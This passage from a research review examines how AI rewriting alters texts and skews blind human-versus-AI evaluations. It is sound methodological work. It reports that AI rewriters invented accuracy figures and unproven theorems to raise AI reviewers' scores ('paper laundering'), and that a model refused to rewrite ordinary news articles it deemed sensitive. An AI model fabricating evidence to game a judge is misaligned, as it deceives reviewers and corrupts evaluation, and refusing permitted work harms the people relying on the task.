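Wang and Luo (2026), in *ECHO*, measured the two kinds of evidence separately. At many conferences, reviewers have also submitted their own papers. Wang and Luo tested whether a computer could match an anonymous review to the reviewer's own submission. They used 298 signed reviews from a publishing platform, with the names removed, and a median of 414 candidate papers per review.

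Their system compares the content of the review with each candidate paper and with the replies its authors wrote to their own reviewers. It also compares the style of the review and the replies, partly by replacing technical terms, citations and numbers with placeholders, so that mostly function words, punctuation and sentence structure remain. A language model then reads the 20 best candidates and helps rank them.

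The researchers repeated the test after an AI had rewritten the reviews. The light rewrite improved grammar and clarity, and the heavy rewrite paraphrased everything into neutral academic English. They measured the evidence in bits, where one bit is enough information to halve the number of candidates.

| | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten | Content information | Style information |
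|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original review | 34.6% | 63.4% | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits |
| Light rewrite | 22.1% | 56.7% | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Heavy rewrite | 20.5% | 49.7% | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits |
| Random ranking | 0.5% | 5.3% | 0 | 0 |

Heavy rewriting removed about 60% of the information in the style but only 3% of the information in the content. The right paper still ranked in the top ten about half the time, over nine times as often as by chance.

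The light rewrite hardly changed either measure of information, yet it caused most of the drop in how often the right paper ranked first. Perhaps the language model that does the final ranking relies on exact phrases that the two measures don't capture.

Wang and Luo also didn't adapt their system to rewritten text, so the results may understate how much information about the source remains. A system tuned to original reviews can fail on rewritten ones because their style is different, even if that information is still there. The 2025 study of research ideas avoided this problem by training classifiers on the rewritten texts.

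### Traces of the author's native language

Style alone carries some information about a person's background. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained two classifiers to guess an author's native language from the title and abstract of a research paper. The classifiers chose from eight options, with American and British English counted separately, so random guessing would be right about one time in eight. Language models then rewrote the abstracts, with instructions ranging from light proofreading to fully improving fluency.

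For papers published up to 2015, one classifier's F1 fell from 0.73 to 0.46 after GPT-4o rewrote the abstracts, and to 0.37 after Gemma 3, a smaller model, rewrote them. The other classifier scored between 0.53 and 0.57 after rewriting. Much of the signal remained, even though these texts contain few ideas that could reveal the answer.

GPT-4o's rewriting didn't affect all authors equally. In the older papers, one classifier correctly labelled 56% of the British authors before the rewriting and 11% after. For American authors, the share rose from 70% to 77%. The rewriting apparently moved British prose towards American conventions, so the classifier labelled British authors as American. For Chinese authors, the share fell from 92% to 53%, but the classifier's "Chinese" labels were correct more often than before.

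The exact figures are uncertain because the language labels are estimates based on authors' names and workplaces, and the classifiers were trained only on original abstracts. But they suggest a problem for evaluators who compare AI with an international group of experts. The common style may be close to how some experts already write and far from how others do.

### Human readers and model judges

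The evidence about human readers is weaker. The 50% guess rate in the 2024 study of research ideas may come from a very small test, and the human plans in the physics study received only grammar corrections. Neither result shows how well people could identify the source after a full paraphrase.

But people can notice some of the things IdeaLens detects. The physics reviewers' clues included narrow scopes and irrelevant tools, so at least some readers would probably still recognize the source after a careful rewrite.

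A model judge might be able to tell the sources apart even if people can't. Rajendhran and colleagues ran their detectors on proposals from the 2024 study. The researchers classified the experts' proposals as human ideas in AI prose, which suggests that they used the restyled versions. IdeaLens labelled 43 of the 48 expert proposals as human and 93 of the 97 AI proposals as AI. For Pangram 4, the counts were 42 and 97. If these were the texts that reviewers saw, the restyling left enough human wording for even a detector of AI prose to separate the two groups, although the experts in the guessing test did no better than chance.

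A language model and a person can use different clues to tell whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The model's training data includes far more AI text than most experts have read, and the model can detect small differences in word frequency that a person wouldn't notice. An evaluator who uses a model as the judge therefore has to test whether that model can still identify the source after rewriting, and repeat the test after switching to a newer version.

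A model that can identify the source when asked won't necessarily do so while scoring. Desai and colleagues told their models to look for signs of AI and explain what they found. When GPT-6.1 Sol had to list its observations before answering, its accuracy on human ideas in AI prose rose by more than 10 points. A judge that only has to give a score may never consider the source, and so may recognize it less often than these accuracy figures suggest.

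### A recognizable source without a biased score

Suppose that 80% of human product reviews and 30% of AI ones mention a useful, specific drawback like the one about the tripod. A judge who has never thought about who wrote the reviews gives one extra point for such a drawback, so the human reviews score half a point higher on average. Someone who guesses "human" when a review mentions a specific drawback and "AI" when it doesn't will correctly identify 80% of the human reviews and 70% of the AI ones. The source is fairly easy to recognize, but the half-point gap is fair because readers benefit from knowing about the drawback.

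Now suppose a second judge doesn't care about drawbacks but dislikes AI. This judge suspects an AI whenever a review lacks a specific drawback, and takes off one point. The AI reviews lose 0.7 points on average and the human reviews lose 0.2, so the gap is again half a point. The second judge takes a point off the same reviews that got no extra point from the first, so the two judges rank the reviews identically. Neither their scores nor a test of how well they can guess the source would show which of them is prejudiced.

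An experiment with false labels could tell the two judges apart. If the evaluator shows both judges the same reviews but swaps the labels "human" and "AI", the first judge's scores will stay the same, while the second judge's will probably change with the labels.

A rewriter could hide the source from both judges by deleting the drawbacks mentioned in the human reviews. This would also remove the half-point gap, which would be an improvement with the second judge. With the first judge, it would make the human reviews look no better than the AI reviews, even though they had been more useful.

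## What the rewriter removes and adds

A rewriter can delete or invent details without being asked. *Raidar* (Mao, Vondrick and colleagues, 2024), which introduced an AI-text detector based on how much a language model edits a text, includes an example. In a story by a human author, the narrator tunes out two people who are yelling and draws a gun. GPT-3.5 Turbo changed "drew my gun" to "reached for my gun" and added a motive that the original doesn't give, "in an effort to regain control of the situation".

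Judges who see only the rewrite can't know about such changes, so evaluators need to find out how common they are and whether they affect human and AI texts equally.

### Thirteen changes to personal stories

The most detailed measurements of style come from *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026). GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 first-person accounts, averaging 244 words each, from sources such as Reddit and oral histories. Each model rewrote each account once with each of three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites. The first prompt asked for an improved story with the same meaning, the second for an improved story that kept the author's voice and emotional tone, and the third only for a rewrite.

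The table shows the average changes under the first prompt. The effect size is the change divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

| Feature | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the text made up of its 50 most frequent words | −11.5% | −1.76 |
| Function words, such as "the" and "of" | −8.4% | −1.13 |
| Vocabulary richness (Honoré's R) | +32.7% | +1.74 |
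| Lexical diversity (MTLD) | +52.7% | +1.59 |
| Word length | +8.5% | +1.50 |
| Variety of three-character sequences | +3.2% | +1.37 |
| Repetition of vocabulary (Yule's K) | −19.9% | −0.91 |
| Commas | +66.6% | +1.40 |
| Dashes | +325.7% | +1.12 |
| Sentence length | +7.1% | +0.33 |
| Emotion words | +14.4% | +0.58 |
| First-person pronouns | −8.6% | −0.57 |
| Contractions | −31.4% | −0.48 |

All three models moved all 13 features in the same direction. The share of accounts with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%.

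Asking for a plain rewrite barely changed the average effect size, which was 1.16 instead of 1.11. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice lowered it by 32%, from 1.11 to 0.76. That prompt cut the effects on emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those on first-person pronouns and function words by only 10% to 15%. Van Nuenen suggests that such a prompt may be better at stopping a model from adding things than from removing them. Evaluators who normalize texts usually want to remove the author's voice, but they also tell the rewriter to leave the content alone, and that instruction might also be worse at preventing removals than additions.

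Some of the changes affect reasoning, which is part of the content. The rewrites had fewer causal connectives such as "because" (effect size −0.47), more abstract nouns such as "realization" (+0.58) and more phrases such as "looking back" (+0.49). The voice-preserving prompt didn't stop the loss of causal connectives. A judge scoring an argument could reasonably mark it down for no longer explaining why one thing follows from another.

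The amount of change also depends on the rewriter. The average effect size was 0.60 for GPT-5.4, 1.29 for Claude and 1.45 for Gemini. Van Nuenen then tried to match each rewrite to its original using only measurable features of style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, where chance is 0.3%. The models that changed the most also hid the original style best, so an evaluator who wants to hide style better may have to accept more off-target changes. However, these rewrites used one-sentence prompts. The prompt in the 2024 study of research ideas listed what the model had to keep, which probably led to fewer changes.

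### Changes of meaning

Van Nuenen checked whether the rewrites kept the meaning of the originals by comparing sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Originals and their rewrites had a similarity of 0.84 to 0.90, compared with 0.22 for random pairs of texts. Van Nuenen concludes that the rewriting mostly changed the form of the accounts, not their content.

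*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used the same embedding model and reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers took 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, each of which the student had revised after an expert commented on it. They gave the first drafts and the experts' comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions ranging from a general revision to correcting only the grammar.

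The models' revisions shifted the embeddings mostly in one direction and further than the students' revisions, which shifted them a little in many directions. This was true even when the models were told to fix only the grammar or make minimal edits. Under the minimal-edit instruction, the models cut pronouns by 31% to 56% and increased adjectives by 40% to 87%. The students typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%.

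In one grammar edit, Claude Haiku reversed a student's premise. The student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready" for the cars. In Haiku's version, "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", yet America still isn't ready until it can introduce the cars efficiently. The edit also dropped the "perhaps" and added a condition. The new premise supports the opposite conclusion, so the argument no longer makes sense, and a judge would blame the student for that.

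The experts' comments may have prompted some content changes, so this isn't a pure test of grammar correction. But the comments probably don't explain the overall pattern, because Abdulhai and colleagues report that they made the models' revisions vary more in direction.

The embeddings can't resolve the disagreement between the two studies. They reflect wording as well as meaning, so a consistent shift could be partly a shift in style. They can also miss a reversal, since swapping "perks" and "cons" leaves a sentence with almost the same words. The self-driving example shows that a grammar edit can reverse a claim, but measuring how often this happens requires comparing the claims one by one.

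Other studies also suggest that models edit heavily. In *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026), language models that edited human draft translations changed 87% to 99% of the segments, while human editors changed 52%. Models may also strengthen claims. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) gives an example in which a reviewer's "interesting analysis" became a "thorough and insightful analysis", which the author of the reviewed paper could read as stronger praise.

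### Scientific prose and reading effort

In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 Turbo improve 3,000 paragraphs from computational linguistics papers. They used ten prompts based on what colleagues and students reported using, such as "Please polish the following text". The rewritten paragraphs had longer words and more commas, but fewer brackets and dates. The researchers note that language models often remove references when asked to improve a text. In a research proposal, a missing reference can make a well-supported claim look like a guess. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may keep more references.

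Readers still preferred the improved versions. Twenty researchers compared 200 pairs of originals and improved versions, with two readers per pair. On a scale from −2 to 2, they favored the improved version by an average of 0.44 points for clarity, 0.25 for excitement and 0.12 for authenticity. The difference in trustworthiness, 0.08 points, wasn't quite significant. The preference might be weaker for typical pairs, because Miletić and Falk chose these from the 300 whose two versions differed most and left out faulty rewrites. The readers also rated how the paragraphs read, which they could do without noticing that a reference was missing.

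In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) studied whether rewriting makes texts easier to read. They had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite 496 news articles, with instructions to keep all the substantive content and add nothing. They then used a model trained on eye-tracking data to predict how long people would look at each word.

| | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 511 words | 496 words |
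| Average word length | 4.95 characters | 5.25 characters |
| Predicted time per word | 229.9 ms | 233.4 ms |
| Predicted time for the article | 117.1 s | 115.6 s |

The rewrites had fewer words, but the words were longer and rarer, so the predicted reading time is only about a second and a half shorter per article. The words were also easier to predict from context, which should have partly offset the extra reading time caused by their length. If the predictions are right, the rewriting made almost no difference to readers' effort. The prediction model's typical error on new texts is 15 to 16 milliseconds per word, over four times the difference between originals and rewrites. Averaging over 496 pairs reduces random errors, but the model was trained on data from people reading newspaper articles, encyclopedic texts and an Agatha Christie novel, so it might be systematically wrong about AI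 prose.

GPT-5.6 Terra also refused to rewrite four of the original 500 articles because it classed their content as sensitive. Cekini and colleagues left these out. In a comparison of human and AI work, this could bias the result if most of the refused texts come from one side, for example because the human experts write more bluntly about drugs or violence.

The "common style" differed between these studies. Lexical diversity rose by 53% in van Nuenen's study and by 32% in the news articles, but Miletić and Falk found that it tended to fall. Van Nuenen's models reduced the share of function words, while the AI editors in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) greatly increased it. The studies also used different genres, models and prompts, any of which could explain these differences.

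The last of these studies also found that AI editing didn't make human texts measurably closer in style to AI-generated ones. By contrast, *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that polishing human papers with a language model made several of their features more like those of AI-written papers. An evaluator therefore can't assume that putting human and AI texts through the same rewriter will give them the same style.

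### Whether AI text changes less

Several researchers have measured whether a language model edits human texts more heavily than AI texts, because a difference would help detect AI text.

Mao and colleagues illustrate this with two restaurant reviews. The human review calls the service "a little high falutin'" and praises the burger in capital letters. The AI review mentions "slightly pretentious service" and calls the burger the best "you will ever taste". When GPT-3.5 Turbo made both more concise, it replaced most of the human review but only trimmed the AI one.

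Even grammar correction changes human texts more than AI texts. Wu, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Who Wrote This?*, had GPT-4o mark the grammar errors in news and stories of at least 300 words. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 edits, while texts by four AI models needed 0 to 10, and often almost none. The researchers also had GPT-4o mini correct the texts and compared the results with the originals. In a randomly chosen pair of one human and one AI text, the correction changed the human text more about 98% of the time for news and 99% for stories.

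The difference isn't always so clear. Mao and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize AI text from how much a rewriter edited it. The classifiers' F1 scores were 95 for code, 88 for restaurant and shop reviews, and 82 for research paper abstracts, but only 60 to 65 for news, stories and student essays. Text length may partly explain the contrast with Wu and colleagues' results, since Mao and colleagues used single paragraphs and their method generally did better on longer texts.

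*Learn-to-Distance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same method on texts by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a different model, Gemma 2, as the rewriter. Given a random human text and a random AI text, the method correctly identified the AI one 83% to 93% of the time, depending on the genre and the AI model. The AI texts were rewritten, polished or expanded versions of human ones, so even a text with human ideas seems to change less in the rewriter if another model has already reworked its prose.

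Zhou and colleagues also offer a geometric explanation. They picture texts as points in space, with the texts that a model might write forming a region. Rewriting moves a text to the nearest point in that region and then adds a small random change. An AI text is already in the region, so only the random change moves it, but a human text usually has to travel some distance to get there. If $R(X)$ is the rewrite of a text $X$ and $d$ is the distance between them, it follows that

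$$E_{\text{human}}\big[d(X, R(X))\big] \geq E_{\text{AI}}\big[d(X, R(X))\big]$$

where $E$ is the average over human or AI texts. The two sides are equal only if the human texts are also in the region. The proof assumes that rewriting works this way, so it explains the measurements but isn't additional evidence for them.

AI texts do change somewhat when rewritten. In *MixDetect* (2026), a tool that estimates how much AI has edited a text gave AI texts higher scores after another round of AI editing. How unequally human and AI texts change can also depend on how the rewriter is trained. *Learning to Rewrite* (2024) describes a way to train a rewriter to change human texts as much as possible and leave AI texts alone, which helps with detection. It might also be possible to train a rewriter to change both by similar amounts, which would suit an evaluator better.

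Human rewriters may reverse the pattern. Several of the professional writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024) said that AI text needed more editing than human text because it was full of clichés and odd metaphors. But hiring people doesn't guarantee a common style either. In *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), human editors revised both human and AI abstracts but did not remove the overall differences between them.

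All of this is about how much the text changes, not how much its quality changes. Correcting thirty spelling mistakes takes many edits and does no harm, while deleting a single "not" can ruin an argument. To compare the effects on quality, researchers would have to run human and AI texts through the same rewriter, have the same judges score all the texts before and after, and check what the rewriter had changed. No one seems to have published such a comparison.

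### How unequal effects can reverse a result

Suppose that a perfect rewriter could put human and AI texts into the chosen style and change nothing else. The difference between their scores would then be the *content gap*. A real rewriter also makes off-target changes, which may raise or lower the scores, so the evaluator measures

$$\text{same-style gap} = \text{content gap} + (\text{effect on AI scores} - \text{effect on human scores})$$

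where the effects are those of the off-target changes.

Here is an invented example. For simplicity, assume the judges don't care about style, so the original scores depend only on content. The rewriter drops specific details from the human texts but has little to drop from the AI ones.

| | Human | AI | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 6.0 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| Effect of off-target changes | −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.4 |
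| Rewritten texts | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.1 |

The human texts were better, but the evaluator reports that the AI ones are.

Scoring the originals as well wouldn't reveal the mistake. Suppose instead that the judges do care about style, and that charm added 0.5 points to the human texts' scores and 0.1 to the AI texts' scores. A perfect rewriter would remove only the charm, and the scores would again go from 6.0 and 5.7 to 5.5 and 5.6. This time the reversal would be correct, because the AI texts had slightly better content. All four scores are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to compare the originals with the rewrites to find out whether the human texts lost charm or evidence.

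If rewriting affects one side's scores slightly more than the other's, this matters only when the gap between them is small. In the 2024 study of research ideas, the AI ideas that the system itself selected scored 0.80 points higher than the human ideas on novelty and 0.17 points higher overall. If rewriting had lowered the human proposals' scores by 0.2 points more than the AI proposals' scores, that would explain the entire overall lead but only a quarter of the lead on novelty. Si's check of the human proposals makes a loss of that size less likely.

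The imbalance can also favor the human experts, for example when they have good ideas but explain them badly, and the rewriter works out what they meant and fills in the missing steps.

| | Human | AI | AI minus human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 5.4 | 5.7 | +0.3 |
| Effect of off-target changes | +0.5 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Rewritten texts | 5.9 | 5.8 | −0.1 |

Now the evaluator reports that the humans did better, although part of their score belongs to the rewriter.

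There is some evidence that polishing can help human texts. In *LLM-REVal*, the average score AI reviewers gave human papers rose from 5.69 to 5.94 after a language model polished 40% of the text. Readers in Miletić and Falk's study found polished paragraphs clearer. In *Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026), language models made physicians' answers to patients more readable and more supportive in tone.

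This kind of help is a problem when it improves the idea itself. Correcting grammar removes a distraction that might have lowered an expert's score, but if the rewriter supplies a missing step in the reasoning, the judges are no longer scoring only the expert's idea. A single edit can both remove a distraction and improve the idea, for example when the rewriter clarifies an ambiguous sentence by picking the more sensible reading.

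### Rewriting twice

Reber and colleagues developed RATE to deal with off-target changes when measuring how much one attribute of a text, such as its length or sentiment, affects a reward model's score. A reward model scores answers, usually so that a developer can train a chatbot to give better ones. RATE could work for any judge who gives scores.

The naive estimate is the average score of the texts that have the attribute minus the average score of those that don't. This estimate is misleading if the two groups also differ in other ways. If the angry reviews in a collection have more typos than the cheerful ones, a reward model that scores texts with typos lower will seem to penalize anger.

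Rewriting each text to add or remove the attribute avoids this, because the evaluator can compare a text with its own rewrite. Let $R(y)$ be the score of a text $y$, and let $\mathrm{Re}(y, 1)$ and $\mathrm{Re}(y, 0)$ be its rewrites with and without the attribute. The single-rewrite estimate is the average of

$$\begin{cases} R(y) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(y) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

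But if the rewriter also fixes typos, the single-rewrite estimate compares a text with typos to one without. RATE therefore replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite that changes the attribute back:

$$\begin{cases} R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(y,0)) & \text{if } y \text{ has the attribute} \\ R(\mathrm{Re}(y,1)) - R(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,1),0)) & \text{if it doesn't} \end{cases}$$

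Both texts have now been through the rewriter, so neither has typos.

To test this, Reber and colleagues picked an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos to the reviews that did. One of these, which began "It wsa great", got a reward of −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also fixed the typos, which raised the reward to −5.6. When GPT-4o made it start with a vowel again, the reward stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that the reward model penalizes opening vowels. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Across the collection, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

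In a second test, the researchers used a sentiment classifier as the reward model and measured the effect of length on its scores. This effect should again be close to zero. They selected reviews to make the correlation between length and positive sentiment increasingly strong. The naive estimate rose with this correlation. The single-rewrite estimate stayed fairly close to zero but drifted downwards, and the double-rewrite estimate hardly moved.

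Nobody knows the true effects for real reward models, but the estimates clearly depend on the method. The naive method gave much larger estimates than RATE for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mostly an artifact of the naive method.

They prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions:

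1. The off-target changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This fails if the rewriter adds examples when it makes a text formal and cuts them when it makes a text chatty.
2. The off-target changes add the same amount to the score whether or not the text has the attribute. This fails if judges mind a missing citation in a formal text but not in a chatty one.

A second pass through the rewriter may also make new changes. Mao and colleagues had a model turn reviews into their opposites and back. A human review of an "awesome little shop" with hard-to-find tires and parts came back as praise for an "amazing small boutique" with "an abundant selection of tires". AI reviews tended to change less. If the second pass keeps embellishing the human texts, the two versions that RATE compares will differ in more than the attribute.

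Even when both assumptions hold, RATE measures the effect of a style, which is not what an evaluator needs to rank human and AI texts. Suppose that this time the rewriter drops the experiment with the two halves of a loaf from the chatty answer about bread. The scores in this example are invented.

| Version of the human answer | Experiment included | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, chatty | Yes | 6.0 |
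| Rewritten to be formal | No | 5.2 |
| Rewritten to be chatty again | No | 5.4 |

By the single-rewrite estimate, chattiness adds 0.8 points. RATE gives 5.4 − 5.2 = 0.2, which is correct because both versions lack the experiment, so its absence cancels out. But the formal version still lacks the experiment when it is compared with the AI's answer. If the AI's answer scores 5.5 in the same formal style, the human answer loses by 0.3 points, and rewriting the AI's answer twice as well won't change that. The rewriter can't restore the experiment because it doesn't see it after the first pass.

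An evaluator who also has a score for the original can do better by subtracting the effect of chattiness from it. A faithful formal version would then have scored an estimated 6.0 − 0.2 = 5.8, and the human answer wins. This estimate still includes the effects of any typos in the original and of any prejudice the judge had after recognizing the author as human. It also assumes that chattiness is worth the same 0.2 points with and without the experiment. Rewriting with GPT-4o is cheap, since Reber and colleagues paid about $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. With human judges, the main expense would be the two additional scores for every text.

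## Do peer reviewers change their verdict when wording changes?

AI reviewers do seem to score a paper higher when its wording sounds more confident. Whether human reviewers do the same is less clear.

In peer review, an evaluator might want to normalize the paper, or the review if the question is whether people or AI models write better reviews. A result about one may not apply to the other.

### AI reviewers and rewritten papers

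Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers gave papers higher scores after a language model rewrote them. They randomly chose 60 submissions to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 rewrote each paper with four prompts, and GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed the original and rewritten versions. Across the 24 combinations of prompt, rewriter and reviewer, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and the increase was statistically significant in nearly every combination. Neighboring verdicts on this scale, such as "marginally above the acceptance threshold" and "accept", are two points apart, so the average gain was a bit less than a quarter of the gap between them.

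Baumann and colleagues use the term *paper laundering* for cosmetic rewriting that raises a paper's scores from AI reviewers without improving the science. The rewriting cost about $0.25 per paper. The GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than Claude did, which could be self-preference, since both rewriters were GPT models.

But the rewrites also changed the papers' content. The rewriter received the AI reviewer's first review and score along with the paper. Its instructions were to fix every weakness, add missing comparisons and aim for a 10, although it couldn't run experiments. Baumann and colleagues read five of the papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the edits were stylistic, such as more confident abstracts and longer lists of contributions. However, one paper had gained a new analysis with invented accuracy figures, another a theorem without a proof,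 and another a section of generic answers to reviewers' questions. Some rewrites also included interpretations of the results that the experiments didn't support.

The models had read the reviews before rewriting the papers, and they made up some of the new evidence. The 0.45-point gain therefore suggests that the reviewers missed the fabrication, but it doesn't show how much the better prose contributed. It also isn't an estimate of what normalization does, because a rewriter that normalizes texts for a blind comparison wouldn't see a review or try to raise the score. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers could have the same models paraphrase the same papers without seeing the reviews or adding content. If most of the gain remained, wording would be the likely cause.

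In the study, the AI judge's scores rose by a point or more even for papers in which the rewriter had invented material. An evaluator therefore can't rely on an AI judge to detect such inventions.

### Changing only how confident a paper sounds

In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of them accepted and half rejected, and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways. Two versions differed in how confident they sounded, and the other two in features that linguists associate with native and non-native writers of English, such as the variety of the vocabulary. They showed the rewriter no reviews and told it to keep the content, length and structure. Depending on the version, between 57% and 80% of the sentences stayed exactly the same. Six AI models then reviewed the versions one at a time.

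The more confident versions did consistently better across the models, and Macharla Vasu and colleagues describe the effect as strong. The wording also affected which strengths and weaknesses the reviewers mentioned. Native versus non-native style had a much smaller effect, which varied by model.

The confidence rewrites changed the text more conspicuously than the fluency rewrites did, so that contrast doesn't necessarily mean that AI reviewers are influenced by confidence and not by fluency. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges per 1,000 words and the confident ones 0.8, a 17-fold difference. On a standard measure of vocabulary diversity, the native-style versions scored 63.9 and the non-native ones 58.0. Because all versions had to be grammatical, the study can't settle Si's worry about the ungrammatical human proposals in the 2024 study of research ideas.

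The originals had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic prose than the confident ones. Part of the effect could come from reviewers penalizing unusually heavy hedging.

Hedges are also partly content, since "may cause bleeding" is a weaker claim than "causes bleeding". Macharla Vasu and colleagues rewrote a sample sentence which said that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. The confident version has "invariably differ", and the cautious one has "tend also to differ". On an automatic check of factual consistency, where 1 is the maximum, the cautious rewrites scored 0.895, the lowest of the four versions. That rose to 0.935 when the hedges and other markers of confidence were removed. So the hedges account for part of the measured change in content, but the methods, data and results were the same in every version.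 A reviewer judging the evidence should have had little reason to change their score.

This matters for normalization because rewriters alter hedges even when nobody asks them to, as in the student essay that lost its "perhaps" in a grammar edit. If a rewriter removes more hedges from the human texts than from the AI texts, an AI judge might favor the human ones for that reason alone.

The paper-laundering study seems to point the other way, since its rewriters added hedges and the scores still rose. On average, they added 52 hedging words per paper and removed 29. They also added 34 words of emphasis, such as "robust", and removed 23. (Baumann and colleagues give the differences as +78% and +45%, but these percentages compare words added with words removed, so the papers didn't end up with 78% more hedges.) The hedges may have raised scores by answering complaints. A reviewer who criticized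 a paper for overclaiming will probably be happier when the new version says the method "may" generalize. The gain could also have come from the extra emphasis or the added content.

Framing may matter more than sentence-level style. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) found that revising papers to score higher, without changing the evidence, raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 1.21 points out of 10. Changing how a paper presented its contribution raised scores more than polishing did.

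### Human reviewers and edited abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Majumder and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers judged abstracts without knowing whether a person or an AI had written the first draft. The researchers took the abstracts of 45 published computer science papers and had GPT-4o write a new one for each from excerpts of the paper, so the human and AI abstracts described the same research. Then 297 people with relevant training, most of them students, each edited three abstracts, 891 in total. Editors earned a $15 bonus if the reviewers accepted one of their abstracts, chosen at random. Half of the editors knew whether a person or an AI had written what they were editing.

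Each edited abstract went to three of the 159 reviewers, who saw it next to the published original and rated it from 0 to 100, where 50 meant the two were equally good. A rating above 50 counted as a vote to accept, and an edited abstract was accepted if it got at least two votes. The edit size in the table is the number of characters an editor inserted, deleted or replaced.

| First draft | Did the editor know the source? | Abstracts | Average edit | Accepted |
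|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 225 | 310 characters | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 219 | 248 characters | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 225 | 245 characters | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 222 | 211 characters | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance is statistically significant. When the editors didn't know the source, the acceptance rate for AI drafts was 2.4 percentage points lower than for human ones (95% confidence interval: about 11 points lower to 6 points higher). When the editors did know, it was 3.7 points higher (about 4 points lower to 12 points higher). These intervals treat the abstracts as independent, but each editor worked on three, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. The study rules out a huge preference for human or AI drafts, but not one that would matter at a competitive conference.

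Telling editors that a draft came from an AI may have raised the acceptance rate, which was 77.3% when they were told and 70.6% when they weren't (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues suggest that the editors who were told made better edits. The amount of editing can't explain the increase, because more heavily edited abstracts were more likely to be accepted, and these editors edited slightly less. If the increase is real, it must come from the kind of edits they made or from something the study didn't measure.

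The reviewers were probably not fully blind to which abstracts had AI drafts. After the editing, Pangram's detector still classified about four fifths of those abstracts as AI-generated. The reviewers had also just answered questions about their own use of language models, which may have made them suspect that AI was involved. Even so, the AI drafts did about as well as the human ones, so either the reviewers didn't notice the AI drafting or it didn't matter much to them.

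Two features of the design may have made differences harder to find. Most reviewers could earn a bonus for staying close to the median rating, which discourages unusual opinions. Reviewers were also asked whether the edited abstract did "adequate justice" to the research, so one who thought it adequate, but no better than the original, might well have moved the slider above 50. That could explain why nearly three quarters of the abstracts were scored as better than a published one.

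Each editor made the changes they thought would get an abstract accepted, rather than rewriting it to a common style. The experiment therefore compares a human draft plus a human editor with an AI draft plus a human editor. Because no reviewer rated the drafts before editing, it can't show whether the reviewers would have preferred one of them as written.

### Scores from AI-assisted reviews

A study that compares reviews should distinguish the score a reviewer gives a paper from the rating someone else gives the review.

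Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, studied the first of these. They ran the AI detector GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and estimated that reviewers had written at least 15.8% of them with AI help. They then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review's score was higher 53.4% of the time. On average, the AI-assisted review scored the paper 0.14 points higher on a scale from 1 to 10.

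The 53.4% shows only that the AI-assisted reviewers were slightly more generous. It doesn't show that people preferred the AI-assisted reviews, because nobody rated the reviews in this study.

Wording is also unlikely to explain the higher scores, because a reviewer who decides on a 5 and then has a chatbot polish the text will still give a 5. It is more likely that the AI influenced the verdict or that more lenient reviewers were more likely to use AI. Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for its quality, but not for differences between reviewers. Russo Latona and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish reviewers who had a model improve their own text from those who had it write the whole review.

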